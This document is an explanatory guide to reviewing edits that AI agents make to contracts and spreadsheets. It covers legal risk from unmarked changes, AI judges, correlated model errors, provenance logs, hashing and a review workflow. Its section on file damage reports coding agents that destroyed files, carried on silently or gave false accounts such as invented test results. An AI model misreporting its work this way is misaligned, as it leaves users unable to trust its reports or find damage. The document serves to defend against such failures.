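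Conrad refused to dismiss Whalen's fraud claim before trial. Under Virginia law, a person can be liable for an agent's fraud, and a jury could find that Rutherford had a duty to disclose the changes and knew that Whalen was relying on the earlier terms. But Conrad decided only that the claim could go to a jury. To prove fraud by concealment, Whalen also needed evidence of "a knowing and a deliberate decision not to disclose a material fact".

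Courts don't always excuse a failure to read. Inman (2010) reports an appeal, also under Virginia law, by homeowners who argued that a Countrywide representative had misled them about a loan. They lost because the closing papers clearly stated terms that contradicted what the representative had told them. Under the rule the court cited, people who have the correct written terms can't reasonably rely on a contrary statement, even if they never read the document. Whalen saw only the last page, but someone who receives a complete contract file by email has all the terms.

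Hennig also had the whole contract, for about thirty hours, and the trial court dismissed his claims because he and his lawyer hadn't reread the final version. On appeal, Judge Deininger sent the case back for trial because the practice of highlighting changes in earlier drafts may have created a duty to disclose this one. The appeals court was unwilling to require parties with such a practice to reread every word of every draft. An agent that marks its edits in five drafts but misses one in the sixth could expose its user to a similar claim, since the other side has come to rely on the markup. The Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethical Considerations When Drafting and Negotiating Contracts* still takes a cautious lesson from Hand's and Hennig's cases and advises lawyers to run a comparison on every draft.

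A party whose AI agent made the edit probably faces much more risk once a person finds out about it. While nobody knows that a "not" was deleted, it's hard to see how anyone could be knowingly and deliberately hiding it. Once someone finds the deletion with the reject-all test, staying silent looks much like the conduct that the California committee called deceit. The safest course is to tell the other side promptly, through a lawyer if there is one.

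A party may lose the benefit of the edit even if it acted innocently. Courts can correct a written contract when both sides were mistaken about its contents, and an edit that neither side noticed may qualify. Deininger adds that, in Wisconsin, even an innocent misrepresentation can be grounds for correction if the other side justifiably relied on it. A covering email stating that all changes are marked could be such a misrepresentation if the agent left one unmarked.

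The rule that made Rutherford potentially liable for his employee's fraud concerns a human agent who can intend to mislead, and these authorities don't settle how it would apply to software. They also don't settle whether a company "knows" about a change that appears in an agent's log or in a redline that no employee opened. A court might treat ignoring an available redline as carelessness, or it might infer knowledge if the change was large and helped the company.

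The party that wants the contract corrected would also have to prove what both sides meant to sign. The Wisconsin and Michigan cases require clear and convincing evidence of this, which is a higher standard than most civil claims require. An unaltered baseline and a dated copy of every draft exchanged would be much better evidence than anyone's memory of the negotiations.

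## Using AI models to check edits

A diff can list every changed cell or word, but somebody still has to decide what each change means. A second AI model can do some of this work. For example, it can detect that changing "shall" to "may" removes a duty, or that a forecast now uses last year's growth rate. Researchers often call a model used this way a judge. Judges have caught errors that other checks missed, but they also raise false alarms, and several judges can make the same mistake.

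### What to give the model and what to ask for

A checking model needs the baseline, the new version and the instruction that the editing agent received. It can't detect the narrowed definition of "Fees" without the baseline, or distinguish a requested change from an accident without the instruction. It also needs any unchanged text or formula that the edit may affect, such as clause 9.2 in that example or the total in the missed row.

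For a workbook, the model needs formulas as well as values, because the frozen forecast shows the same figure before and after the edit. Pasting in every cell works badly, according to *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026). A large sheet can exceed the amount of text a model accepts, and the model may misread which row or column a value is in. Cheng's tool first sends the model a summary that groups cells with the same data type and formula in relative notation. In one example, 909 formulas that multiply price by quantity become a single entry with four sample values. The model then requests the full contents of the ranges it needs.

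Cheng reports better accuracy on 50 test queries but also sells the software. The summary works better for checking formulas than for checking typed figures. It shows only the values at the edges of each range, so a wrong sales figure in row 400 wouldn't appear.

The model should return specific findings. A single score for how well two versions match is much less useful, and Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's similarity scores were a poor guide to real damage. For the frozen forecast, a good finding would contain:

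- **Location:** Summary!B1.
- **Old meaning:** the forecast is total sales increased by this year's growth rate.
- **New meaning:** the forecast is 126,000 whatever the inputs are.
- **Evidence:** the exact contents of the cell in both versions.

A script can then look up the quoted contents in the two files and reject any finding that misquotes them.

Splitting the question into parts may also help. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about non-disclosure agreements. It asks whether the citations are valid, whether they are on topic, whether the evidence covers every defined term it depends on, and whether it supports the answer, rather than asking a model whether the answer is right given the whole contract. The researchers present this as a heuristic borrowed from work on human judgement. For the softened duty, the equivalent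 questions would be whether the old sentence required the supplier to report, whether the new one does, and whether anyone asked for the change.

Researchers score an AI judge by comparing its findings with planted errors or experts' verdicts. Accuracy can mislead when errors are rare, because a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate on 2,000 cells with 10 errors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors the judge catches and the share of correct items it passes, so the same judge would score 50%.

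### A judge for financial workbooks

Yen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the workbooks in MBABench. The judge received a list of criteria, a reference solution and the agent's workbook. It marked each criterion as passed or failed, and for each failure it gave the location, an explanation and the expected result.

Experts then gave their own verdicts on 17 criteria for each of 24 workbooks, 408 verdicts in all. The judge had an accuracy of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Of its 34 disagreements with the experts, 24 were about formatting. On the nine criteria that concern results and formulas, its verdicts matched theirs in 206 of 216 cases.

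The judge also caught two faults that comparing values would have missed: the hardcoded columns in the trading simulation, and the sum of the wrong quarters that happened to give the expected number. The judge agreed with the experts on the hardcoding criterion for 21 of the 24 workbooks.

The researchers also planted errors in correct solutions. The judge caught hardcoded values in all five workbooks that had them and range errors in all six, but it missed both errors in absolute references. Those misses are worrying because a missing dollar sign can put the wrong rate into the example workbook, although two cases are very few.

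For workbooks longer than two million characters, the judge used tools to look up particular sheets and formulas instead of reading the whole file. Its balanced accuracy was 0.89 on these workbooks and 0.83 on the ones it checked without tools. Because the workbooks were different, this doesn't prove that the tools helped, but a judge can apparently be accurate even on large files.

Results on real edits will probably be somewhat worse, because the judges in these tests had a reference solution that showed the right answer. A baseline shows the right answer only for the parts that shouldn't have changed. Each verdict also covered a whole workbook, so a judge could correctly fail a workbook for hardcoding without listing every hardcoded cell.

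It's safer to have the checker report problems than fix them. In *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, even leading models struggled to diagnose and correct errors. A checker that can change the document may also damage correct parts of it, and an overall score may not show this damage. Dechtiar and colleagues therefore count repairs (wrong answers made right) separately from regressions (right answers made wrong). After they used these counts to revise their system, its regression rate fell from 5.3% to 0.9%, and from 4.4% to 1.2% on a separate set of contracts.

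### Planted contradictions in contracts

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) built CLAUSE, the largest test on contracts, from one public collection of commercial contracts and one of non-disclosure agreements. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant about 24,000 flaws in 7,514 contract files: vague wording, omissions, misused terms, broken structure or cross-references, and direct inconsistencies. Each flaw conflicted either with another part of the contract or with US law. They used a second Gemini prompt to remove weak examples. Three language-technology researchers then reviewed a sample and accepted 98.6% of it.

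The first task was to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The contracts included originals as well as altered ones. These are the results for commercial contracts with direct internal inconsistencies:

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Originals flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 83% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 74% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 95% | 48% |
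| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 43% |

Three of the four models flagged the original contracts more often than the altered ones, according to rates calculated from the accuracy, precision and detection rate given in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 90% of the altered contracts only because it flagged nearly every contract. Across all types of flaw and both collections, no model had an accuracy above 56%.

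These models are much weaker than those available in December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The question was also part of the problem, because real contracts contain vague and inconsistent passages that nobody planted, and "yes" may often have been a fair answer for an original contract. A reviewer will learn more by asking what a particular change does than by asking whether the contract has problems.

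In another task, the models had to point out each flaw and explain it. A finding counted as correctly located if it shared at least one sentence with the planted flaw. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms.

Two AI judges then rated the explanations out of 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity, but only from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When the models had to cite the law that a clause broke, even the best one named the right law less than 14% of the time. A clear explanation is therefore weak evidence that a finding is right.

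CLAUSE also leaves out the edits that are hardest to see, which change a contract's meaning without creating a contradiction. Its internal flaws make one part of a contract conflict with another. A model that looked only for such conflicts would miss the narrowed definition of "Fees", which doesn't conflict with anything.

### Audit agents and research reports

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested models that check claims against a record of the work behind them. Their system carries out scientific analyses and saves every query, result and version of its code, which an audit agent can then search.

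The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them. They changed numbers and sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed stated limitations, or described checks that nobody had done. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of false claims.

The auditor's average F1 score was 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with just the report. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1. Labelling every claim as misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have flagged very few of the false claims without the record.

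The auditor's performance also depended on how the record was organised. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one, the report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The auditor noticed in only three of six audits, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In the other, the report dropped a warning about using the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it at the end. The auditor missed this in all three audits; the evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

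Queen and colleagues then tested whether an audit agent helps people. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| Measure | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
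| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The first group also wasn't allowed to use any AI tools, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the audit agent itself and how much from having any AI help. Even with the agent, people found on average only about 10% of the planted errors, though the researchers had removed the easiest ones beforehand. Reports that matched no planted error weren't necessarily wrong, since the paper may have already contained other errors.

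These results probably carry over better to workbooks than to contracts. Figures in research reports and workbooks both come from data and calculations, so an auditor can trace them back and find a mismatch. A contract term comes from what the parties agreed. Nothing in the contract itself shows that the liability cap should be 1,200,000, so the auditor needs the baseline, the instruction and the correspondence. But some of the planted errors do resemble contract edits, such as removing a limitation from a report, which is much like removing an exception from a clause.

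Half of the claims in the automated test were false, whereas most changes in a normal edit are fine, so a much smaller share of a checker's flags would be worth reading in normal use than in the test.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an agent changes 2,000 cells and gets 10 wrong, and an AI checker is right 88% of the time on both wrong and correct cells. The checker would flag about 9 of the wrong cells, along with 12% of the 1,990 correct ones, or about 239. The reviewer would then have about 248 flags to read, and fewer than 4% would be real errors.

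In general, if a share p of the items are bad, and the checker flags a share s of the bad items and a share f of the sound ones, then:

precision = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The 88% matches MBABench's balanced accuracy, but that figure is an average of two rates. The accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 score that Yen and colleagues report imply that their judge flagged roughly 79% of faults and passed roughly 97% of sound items. At those rates, the reviewer would get about 8 true flags and 60 false ones, which is much better, though most of the flags would still be false.

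The remedy is to show the model fewer correct cells. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 changed cells contain typed figures, which a script matches to an export from the accounting system. A diff in relative notation shows that another 400 contain copies of one formula, which a person reads once and approves. This leaves 100 cells for the model. The table uses the 88% checker again.

| What the model checks | Bad cells included | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
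|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 changed cells | 10 | 9 | 239 | 4% |
| 100 cells, if the rules removed no bad ones | 10 | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| 100 cells, if the rules removed two bad ones | 8 | 7 | 11 | 39% |

If the rules clear two cells that contain errors, the reviewer still finds 7 of the 9 errors and reads 18 flags instead of 248. The shorter list may well lead to more corrections, since few people would read all 248 flags carefully. Any rule that clears cells still needs testing with planted errors, because the model does not check the cells that the rule clears.

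Static analysers and a list of formulas that have become numbers can help choose which cells to check. The selection should also include unchanged items that the edit may have affected, such as the total in the missed-row example. For a contract, searching for changes to operative words narrows the forty-one tracked changes in the softened-duty example to one or two, and the model can then explain what each does.

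### Models that make the same mistakes

Another way to cut false alarms is to keep only the flags that two models agree on. Models don't err independently, but if they did, both would flag a sound cell with probability 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%. The 239 false flags would then fall to 29, and about 8 of the 10 errors would still be flagged.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence that AI models tend to make the same errors. The study had models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err on the same items. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

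If two checkers each have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation ρ, both are wrong about the same item with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). With e = 0.12 and ρ = 0.56, this is 7.4% instead of 1.4%. The second model then reduces the 239 false flags only to about 146. (This assumes that the correlation is the same for bad and sound cells, which nobody has measured for document edits.)

Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

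k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be matters of opinion.

The risk is presumably greatest when the same model makes and checks the edit. If it misreads "this year's rate" once, it may well misread it again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right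 if it would have given them itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

Switching to another company's model is easy but may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, regardless of which company made the models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for models from the same company. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run), but the small models were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

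Giving the checker better evidence probably helps more than adding checkers. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge factual claims, some with an altered number or name. Working from memory, all three wrongly accepted the same claim 3 times as often as independent errors would predict for numbers, and 18 times as often for names. When the models also had a trusted reference text, they never all accepted a false claim. The claims were short and the references reliable, so checking a long contract would be harder. But the baseline can serve as the reference when reviewing edits. The checker should get it in a fresh session, without the editing agent's justification for its changes.

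## Tracing edits and figures to their sources

A diff or an AI checker can show that Summary!B1 in the example workbook now holds the fixed number 126,000, but not who or what put it there, or why anybody should believe it. Logs and saved versions help identify who or what made the change. Supporting the number itself takes citations, which lead from a figure or clause back to the ledger entry, page or email it came from. A workbook's log may record who typed in a growth rate of 5%, and when, while nothing explains where the 5% came from.

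### A record of one edit

A provenance record shows who or what changed an item, when, how and from which source. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives a general model for such records. In this model, an entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file, the contents of a cell or a written request. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

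A record of the frozen forecast might look like this (the times are invented):

| Part of the model | Frozen forecast |
|---|---|
| Entities used | The baseline workbook and the request to tidy the Summary sheet |
| Activity | An editing session from 14:05 to 14:07 |
| Entity produced | A new workbook in which Summary!B1 holds 126,000 |
| Agent | The AI agent, with the name and version of its model |
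| Delegation | The AI agent acted for the analyst who made the request |
| Derivation | 126,000 is the stored value of the old formula, =Sales!B14*(1+Inputs!B1) |

In W3C's definition of delegation, whoever hands over the work "retains some responsibility for the outcome", so the analyst stays on the record.

The derivation is the most useful line for a reviewer because it shows that a formula produced 126,000 from sales of 120,000 and growth of 5%. The fix is to restore the formula, so nobody needs to search for a document that contains the number.

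Filling in that line takes some judgement because W3C doesn't specify when one entity counts as derived from another. It does point out that using something isn't enough, since a painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas. In the wrong-rate example, a log could show that the agent read both growth rates before it wrote the forecast, but only the formula shows which rate the forecast depends on.

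The model also doesn't specify how detailed a record must be. A record stating only that one workbook is a revision of another would be correct but nearly useless. Even a complete record doesn't mean the edit was good, because every line of the table is true of an edit that broke the forecast.

### Excel's change log

Excel keeps a log of its own, which users open with the Show Changes command. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry gives the change, its place and time, the person who made it and the previous value. The log goes back 365 days. (Some guides still give 60 days, which was the limit in Excel for the web before Microsoft extended it.)

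The Show Changes log covers values and formulas, including sorting, moving, inserting and deleting. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, it leaves out formatting, charts, PivotTable operations, filtering and hiding cells. An agent could therefore hide a row without creating an entry, and Spreadsheet Compare doesn't report hidden rows either.

Entries can also lose their detail or disappear. The previous value may be missing if code or an add-in made the change. Uploading the file, saving a copy or replacing the file can empty the log, and so can an edit in an older version of Excel. Anyone who opens the workbook in Excel for the web may also find a menu option that clears the log for everybody. How much survives of the frozen forecast therefore depends on how the agent made the edit:

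| How the agent made the edit | What the log probably shows |
|---|---|
| Copilot's built-in editing | The new number and the previous value |
| A macro or another company's add-in | The new number, perhaps without the previous value |
| A script that edits a separate copy, which someone then uploads | Nothing |

An empty log is therefore no evidence that nobody edited the workbook. It's a reason to look for an earlier version.

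In the spring of 2026, Excel for the web began to mark edits that people made with Copilot, according to *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026). The log covers a year, so it may still contain older Copilot edits that carry only the person's name. In November, Microsoft started grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards for test users on Windows, according to Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The cards save reading time, but a reviewer looking for one frozen formula still has to open them.

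Copilot can also answer questions about a workbook's history, including which changes it made itself. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* states that Copilot reports only what the change history contains. This makes its answers better grounded than a model's recollection of the session, but they have the same gaps as the change history, and the model may make mistakes in summarising it. Copilot also highlights changed cells in colour, but Microsoft describes the highlights as lasting during a Copilot turn, so a later reviewer shouldn't count on them.

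### Saved versions, agent logs and summaries

Version history keeps whole earlier copies of the file, so a reviewer can recover a formula that the change log has lost. It includes no explanation of the differences, so the reviewer has to compare the copies, and one saved version may combine the work of an agent and several people. Since July, Copilot in desktop Excel has also worked in workbooks with AutoSave turned off, where there may be no saved version between the baseline and the end of a long session.

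The harness around an agent can log each command the model issues and the result that comes back. This log may be the only record of the original request, the order of the steps and any script the agent wrote. But it may not show what each command changed. If an entry shows only that the agent ran "tidy.py", the script could have changed one cell or ten thousand, so the log is much more useful if someone also keeps the script and the files from before and after it ran.

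An agent's closing summary is weaker evidence than a log kept by the application. Excel logs a change to a cell whether or not the change was intended. The model writes its summary afterwards from the text still in its context, which won't mention an accidental change that went undetected. In long sessions, the harness may also have condensed earlier text to save space. Unlike the log, the summary can give a reason for a choice. A reviewer can confirm the changes it lists, then check the diff for any it omits.

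### When agents damage files

Reports of file damage show how unreliable an agent's own account can be. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, working on users' own computers. The most common kind of damage was overwriting (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%).

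In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in the other 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of discovery was known. But people can only report damage they have found, and a missing folder is much easier to notice than a formula replaced by a fixed value. Silent damage to workbooks and contracts would therefore rarely appear in a collection like this.

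In 40% of cases with a known outcome, some or all of the data was permanently lost, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Git helped in some of the easier cases, but it tracks only the files someone has added to it, and it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete or overwrite.

The researchers' answer is YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. It works like this:

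1. The agent's changes go to a holding area, and the real files stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes too, in a journal that it only ever adds to.
4. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent can't do this for itself.

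The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, the agent avoided the harm only once, by asking the user first. With it, the agent spotted and undid the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it saw the changes and judged them normal. In one of them, a setup script had overwritten the user's settings, and the agent considered this "safe and expected". The real files were intact in all three, so a user could have rejected the changes.

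Those three cases are the closest to silent semantic corruption. Replacing a formula with its current value could easily look like routine tidying, so an agent reviewing its own work may well accept it. YoloFS would also list the workbook only as a changed file, as it would after a correct edit. But it would give the reviewer an untouched original to compare with the new version before that version replaces it.

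YoloFS runs on Linux, and somebody has to install it before the damage happens. It can't retrieve a secret that has already leaked, so it asks the user before an agent reads certain files. Edits made inside an online service, such as Excel for the web, don't pass through the computer's files. But the basic arrangement needs no special software. An agent can work on a copy, and a person can replace the original with it after the review.

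### Showing that the baseline is unaltered

Every comparison with a baseline assumes that nobody has changed the baseline since its approval. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from all the bytes in a file, can confirm this. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single "not" in a contract gives a completely different code, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same code. On Windows, the PowerShell command Get-FileHash calculates the hash.

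The person who approves the baseline should record its hash somewhere the agent can't write, such as an email to the reviewer. Before comparing versions, the reviewer calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the baseline is the approved file, byte for byte. A hash saved in the same folder gives much less protection, because anyone who replaces the baseline can replace the hash too.

Matching hashes don't show that the approved version was correct. If the hashes differ, they don't show what changed or who changed it, and the difference may be harmless, because opening and saving a workbook in Excel can rewrite parts of the file without altering any formulas. It's also worth hashing the version that passes review, so whoever signs or sends it can confirm that it's the same one.

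Logs can use hashes too. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, each entry gets the code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Each code depends on the one before, so altering or removing an entry in the middle makes every later code wrong. Someone with full control of the log could still recalculate the codes or cut off the last few entries, so a copy of the latest code needs to be kept elsewhere.

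### What supports a figure or clause

A typed number has no formula behind it, so its support has to come from outside the cell. A good citation names the document, its version and the exact place, such as a cell, a page and table, or a numbered clause. The version matters because edits can move the cited content. In the example workbook, "Sales!B14" correctly cites the total in the baseline, but after the missed-row edit that cell holds the late item of 8,000. Quoting the cited number or words beside the address makes this kind of mismatch easy to see.

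Contract terms need support from an instruction or an agreement, because a ledger can't show what a term ought to be. For example, an email in which both sides accept a cap equal to all the fees can support a liability cap of 1,200,000. A standard clause from the firm's playbook supports the wording, but it doesn't show that the other side agreed to it.

Suppose the growth rate of 5% in Inputs!B1 cites page 12 of a board paper. The reviewer can check this in four steps, stopping at the first failure:

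1. **The source exists.** There is a board paper with that title and date, and this is the version the citation means.
2. **The cited place holds the claim.** Page 12 gives a growth rate for sales, rather than for costs or staff numbers.
3. **It supports the exact number or wording.** The page gives 5% for this year, and not "4% to 5%" or 5% over two years.
4. **Nothing material is missing.** No footnote limits the 5% to existing customers, and no later paper has revised it.

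The first two steps are quick, and a script can handle much of them. The third needs careful reading, even when the source is respectable. For example, Panko seems to have read a mining-company survey differently than Powell and colleagues did.

The fourth step is the hardest because the reviewer has to look beyond the cited passage. A contract summary might correctly cite clause 9.2 for the liability cap but leave out clause 6.3, which lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality. The summary would mislead readers even though the contract supports every statement in it.

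### How far to trust a model's citations

Models can fail at any of these steps. The best model in the 2025 CLAUSE tests named the right law less than 14% of the time, but that rate shouldn't be applied to an agent that cites a page it has just read. In Queen and colleagues' 2026 tests, the AI auditor often missed the coverage figure, which is another reason to include the quoted number in the citation and not just a pointer to a file.

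In July 2026, Copilot in Excel gained inline citations that link to the exact content behind a response. The announcement, as reproduced by Releasebot, describes them as a way to help users verify information but includes no figure for how often the linked content supports the response. A team that depends on these links can measure this itself by applying the four steps to a random sample of citations. As with planted faults, a small sample can miss failures, so even if all 50 citations in a sample pass, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%.

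Small failure rates add up for citations, as they do for formulas. If each of the twelve monthly sales figures had a citation with an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all twelve were sound would be 54%.

Whether citations lead people to check more or only to trust more probably depends on how much work checking takes. Neither Vasconcelos and colleagues' work on explanations nor the loan-document study tested citations, but in both, people did better when the comparison was easy to make. A link that opens the source passage beside the figure is therefore probably more useful than the title of a long document. Citing a document can make a figure look researched even if nobody opens it.

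A firm could test whether its reviewers check citations by planting a few wrong ones. If reviewers approve a figure whose link leads to the wrong page, the links are making them more confident without leading them to check the source. Counting clicks is less informative, since a reviewer can open a page without comparing it to the figure.

### From the cited figure to the displayed one

A citation supports a number when it enters the workbook, but it doesn't show whether the formulas then use that number correctly. In the wrong-rate example, both growth rates could be cited correctly, and the forecast would still be 125,760 because its formula uses the wrong one. In the missed-row example, all thirteen sales figures could match their invoices while the total leaves out the last one.

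A citation can stay attached to a figure that no longer matches it. Suppose December's sales cell holds 10,000, with a comment citing an invoice for that amount. Someone asks an agent to take 20% sales tax out of the figures, and the agent changes the cell to =10000/1.2. The cell now shows 8,333, but the comment still cites the invoice for 10,000. Anyone who checks the invoice has to work out whether the difference is right. If the figures already excluded tax, the new figure is wrong, even though the invoice is genuine.

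The reviewer therefore has to follow the whole path from the source to the typed number, and then through each formula to the figure on the Summary sheet. Citations link the typed number to its source. Excel's Trace Precedents command, which draws arrows to a formula from the cells it refers to, helps the reviewer follow the formulas. When an approved baseline exists, a formula diff shortens the job because the reviewer only has to recheck the parts of the path that changed.

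Source notes in contracts have the same weakness. A note beside clause 9.2 might cite the email that agreed the cap. If the agent then narrows the definition of "Fees" in clause 1, the cap falls by 900,000, even though 9.2 still has the agreed wording and the note still cites a real email about the right clause.

### A clean document and a full record

Reviewers want every change explained, but the document's final recipient often shouldn't see the explanations. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, studied what happens when a model puts these explanations in the document itself. They use the term "revision trace" for a remark in the finished text about something the model removed or replaced. For example, a user who plans to share a file asks the model to remove a password from it, and the model deletes the password but adds a comment that repeats it.

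In three public collections of chats, 8.8% of 26,753 revision requests led to such a trace. Withdrawals led to one most often. In the largest collection, 36.8% of replies to a withdrawal left a trace, compared with 5.4% of replies when the user replaced one item with another.

The researchers then gave six models 100 tasks, such as writing a brief, a data report or a message to a colleague. When the user asked for an item and later withdrew it, about half of the results mentioned the edit. A reader who saw only the result could recover the withdrawn item about 13% of the time. Removing the sentence about the edit nearly always solved the problem, while removing an unrelated sentence of similar length made almost no difference.

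These rates count the model's whole reply, including any remarks before and after the document. Within the document, the automatic check found traces in 4.6% of chat results and 13.8% of results from agents working with files. A human audit lowered these rates to 3.6% and 7.6%. Most of the risk therefore comes from forwarding a reply unedited. None of the tasks involved editing a contract or a workbook, so the rates for those could be quite different.

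Simply telling the model that the recipient would see everything reduced traces from 59.8% to 36.4% of results. Separating the document from the remarks worked better, as these results for chats show:

| Defence | Produced a document | Mentioned the edit | Item recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 56.9% | 13.7% |
| Separate field for the text to share | 82.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, with another field for edit notes | 78.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
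| Only the body of the reply goes out | 95.4% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Filter that removes sentences about edits | 98.1% | 10.2% | 1.3% |

The separate fields nearly eliminated disclosure, but about a fifth of requests produced no usable document. Most of those failures came from one model, so separate fields might be the best option with another model. The filter relied on a list of the withdrawn items and their other names, which an ordinary office wouldn't have ready.

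Keeping sensitive material out of the session is safer than withdrawing it later. An item was recoverable from 14.7% of results when users asked for it and then changed their minds, but from 4.3% when they ruled it out at the start of an equally long conversation.

A revision trace could weaken a party's position in a negotiation. Suppose the customer in the example contract considers accepting a cap of 300,000 as a last resort, then tells the agent to leave that out of the draft. If a comment in the draft reads "fallback cap of 300,000 removed as requested", the supplier learns that the customer might accept that cap.

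The recipient should get a clean document, and the reviewer should get a separate record with the request, the agent's reasons, the logs and the baseline. The application and the harness can log the edits, so the record shouldn't depend on the model writing good notes. Saving a copy of a workbook to send out clears the change log in the copy, which suits the recipient but means the original has to stay on file. Microsoft warns that clearing the log doesn't remove every trace of past changes, so the sender should still check the copy for comments and hidden sheets.

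A customer who keeps drafts private should still show the other party to a contract every change that affects them. The redline should compare the new version with the last draft the other party saw, leaving out the versions the customer tried and abandoned in between.

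## Planning and carrying out a review

Every kind of check misses some errors, so a reviewer needs several. Doing quick mechanical checks before slow reading saves time, because an edit that fails them may have to be sent back anyway. Firms in London's financial district also work in stages when they audit the spreadsheets behind large deals. *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (Croll, 2007) describes how they inspect the formulas first, then check the accounting, then vary key inputs such as interest rates. If anyone changes the spreadsheet during the accounting check, the auditors inspect the formulas again.

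### A working order

1. **Fix the baseline and the scope before the agent starts.** Store the approved version where the agent can't write. List what the agent may change and what the request requires it to change.
2. **Test for changes outside the scope.** Run a preservation check on a workbook or the reject-all test on a contract.
3. **Compare the versions.** Go through the changed formulas, values and words, and look for required changes that are missing.
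4. **Test the calculations or definitions.** Change inputs in a copy of the workbook. In a contract, follow the changed definitions and every cross-reference, and check the operative words.
5. **Trace the key figures and terms.** Follow each one from the place where a reader sees it back to its source.
6. **Read what remains.** Someone who knows the business reads the changes that no rule has settled.
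7. **Record the decision.** Identify the exact file, the checks and their results, and anything nobody checked.

The scope for the new insurance clause in the example contract might be: "Add a new clause 9 on insurance. Renumber the later clauses. Make every cross-reference point to the same clause as before. Don't change any other wording."

The scope has to come first because seeing a finished edit influences how people judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the same reason, the person doing step 6 should write down any concerns before opening an AI checker's findings.

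*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance on checking government analysis, requires some independence between the analyst and the person who checks the work. When an agent makes the edit, the person who wrote the request is in the analyst's position. That person can run the first five steps, but if they misunderstand which growth rate applies, they will probably approve a forecast that has the same mistake.

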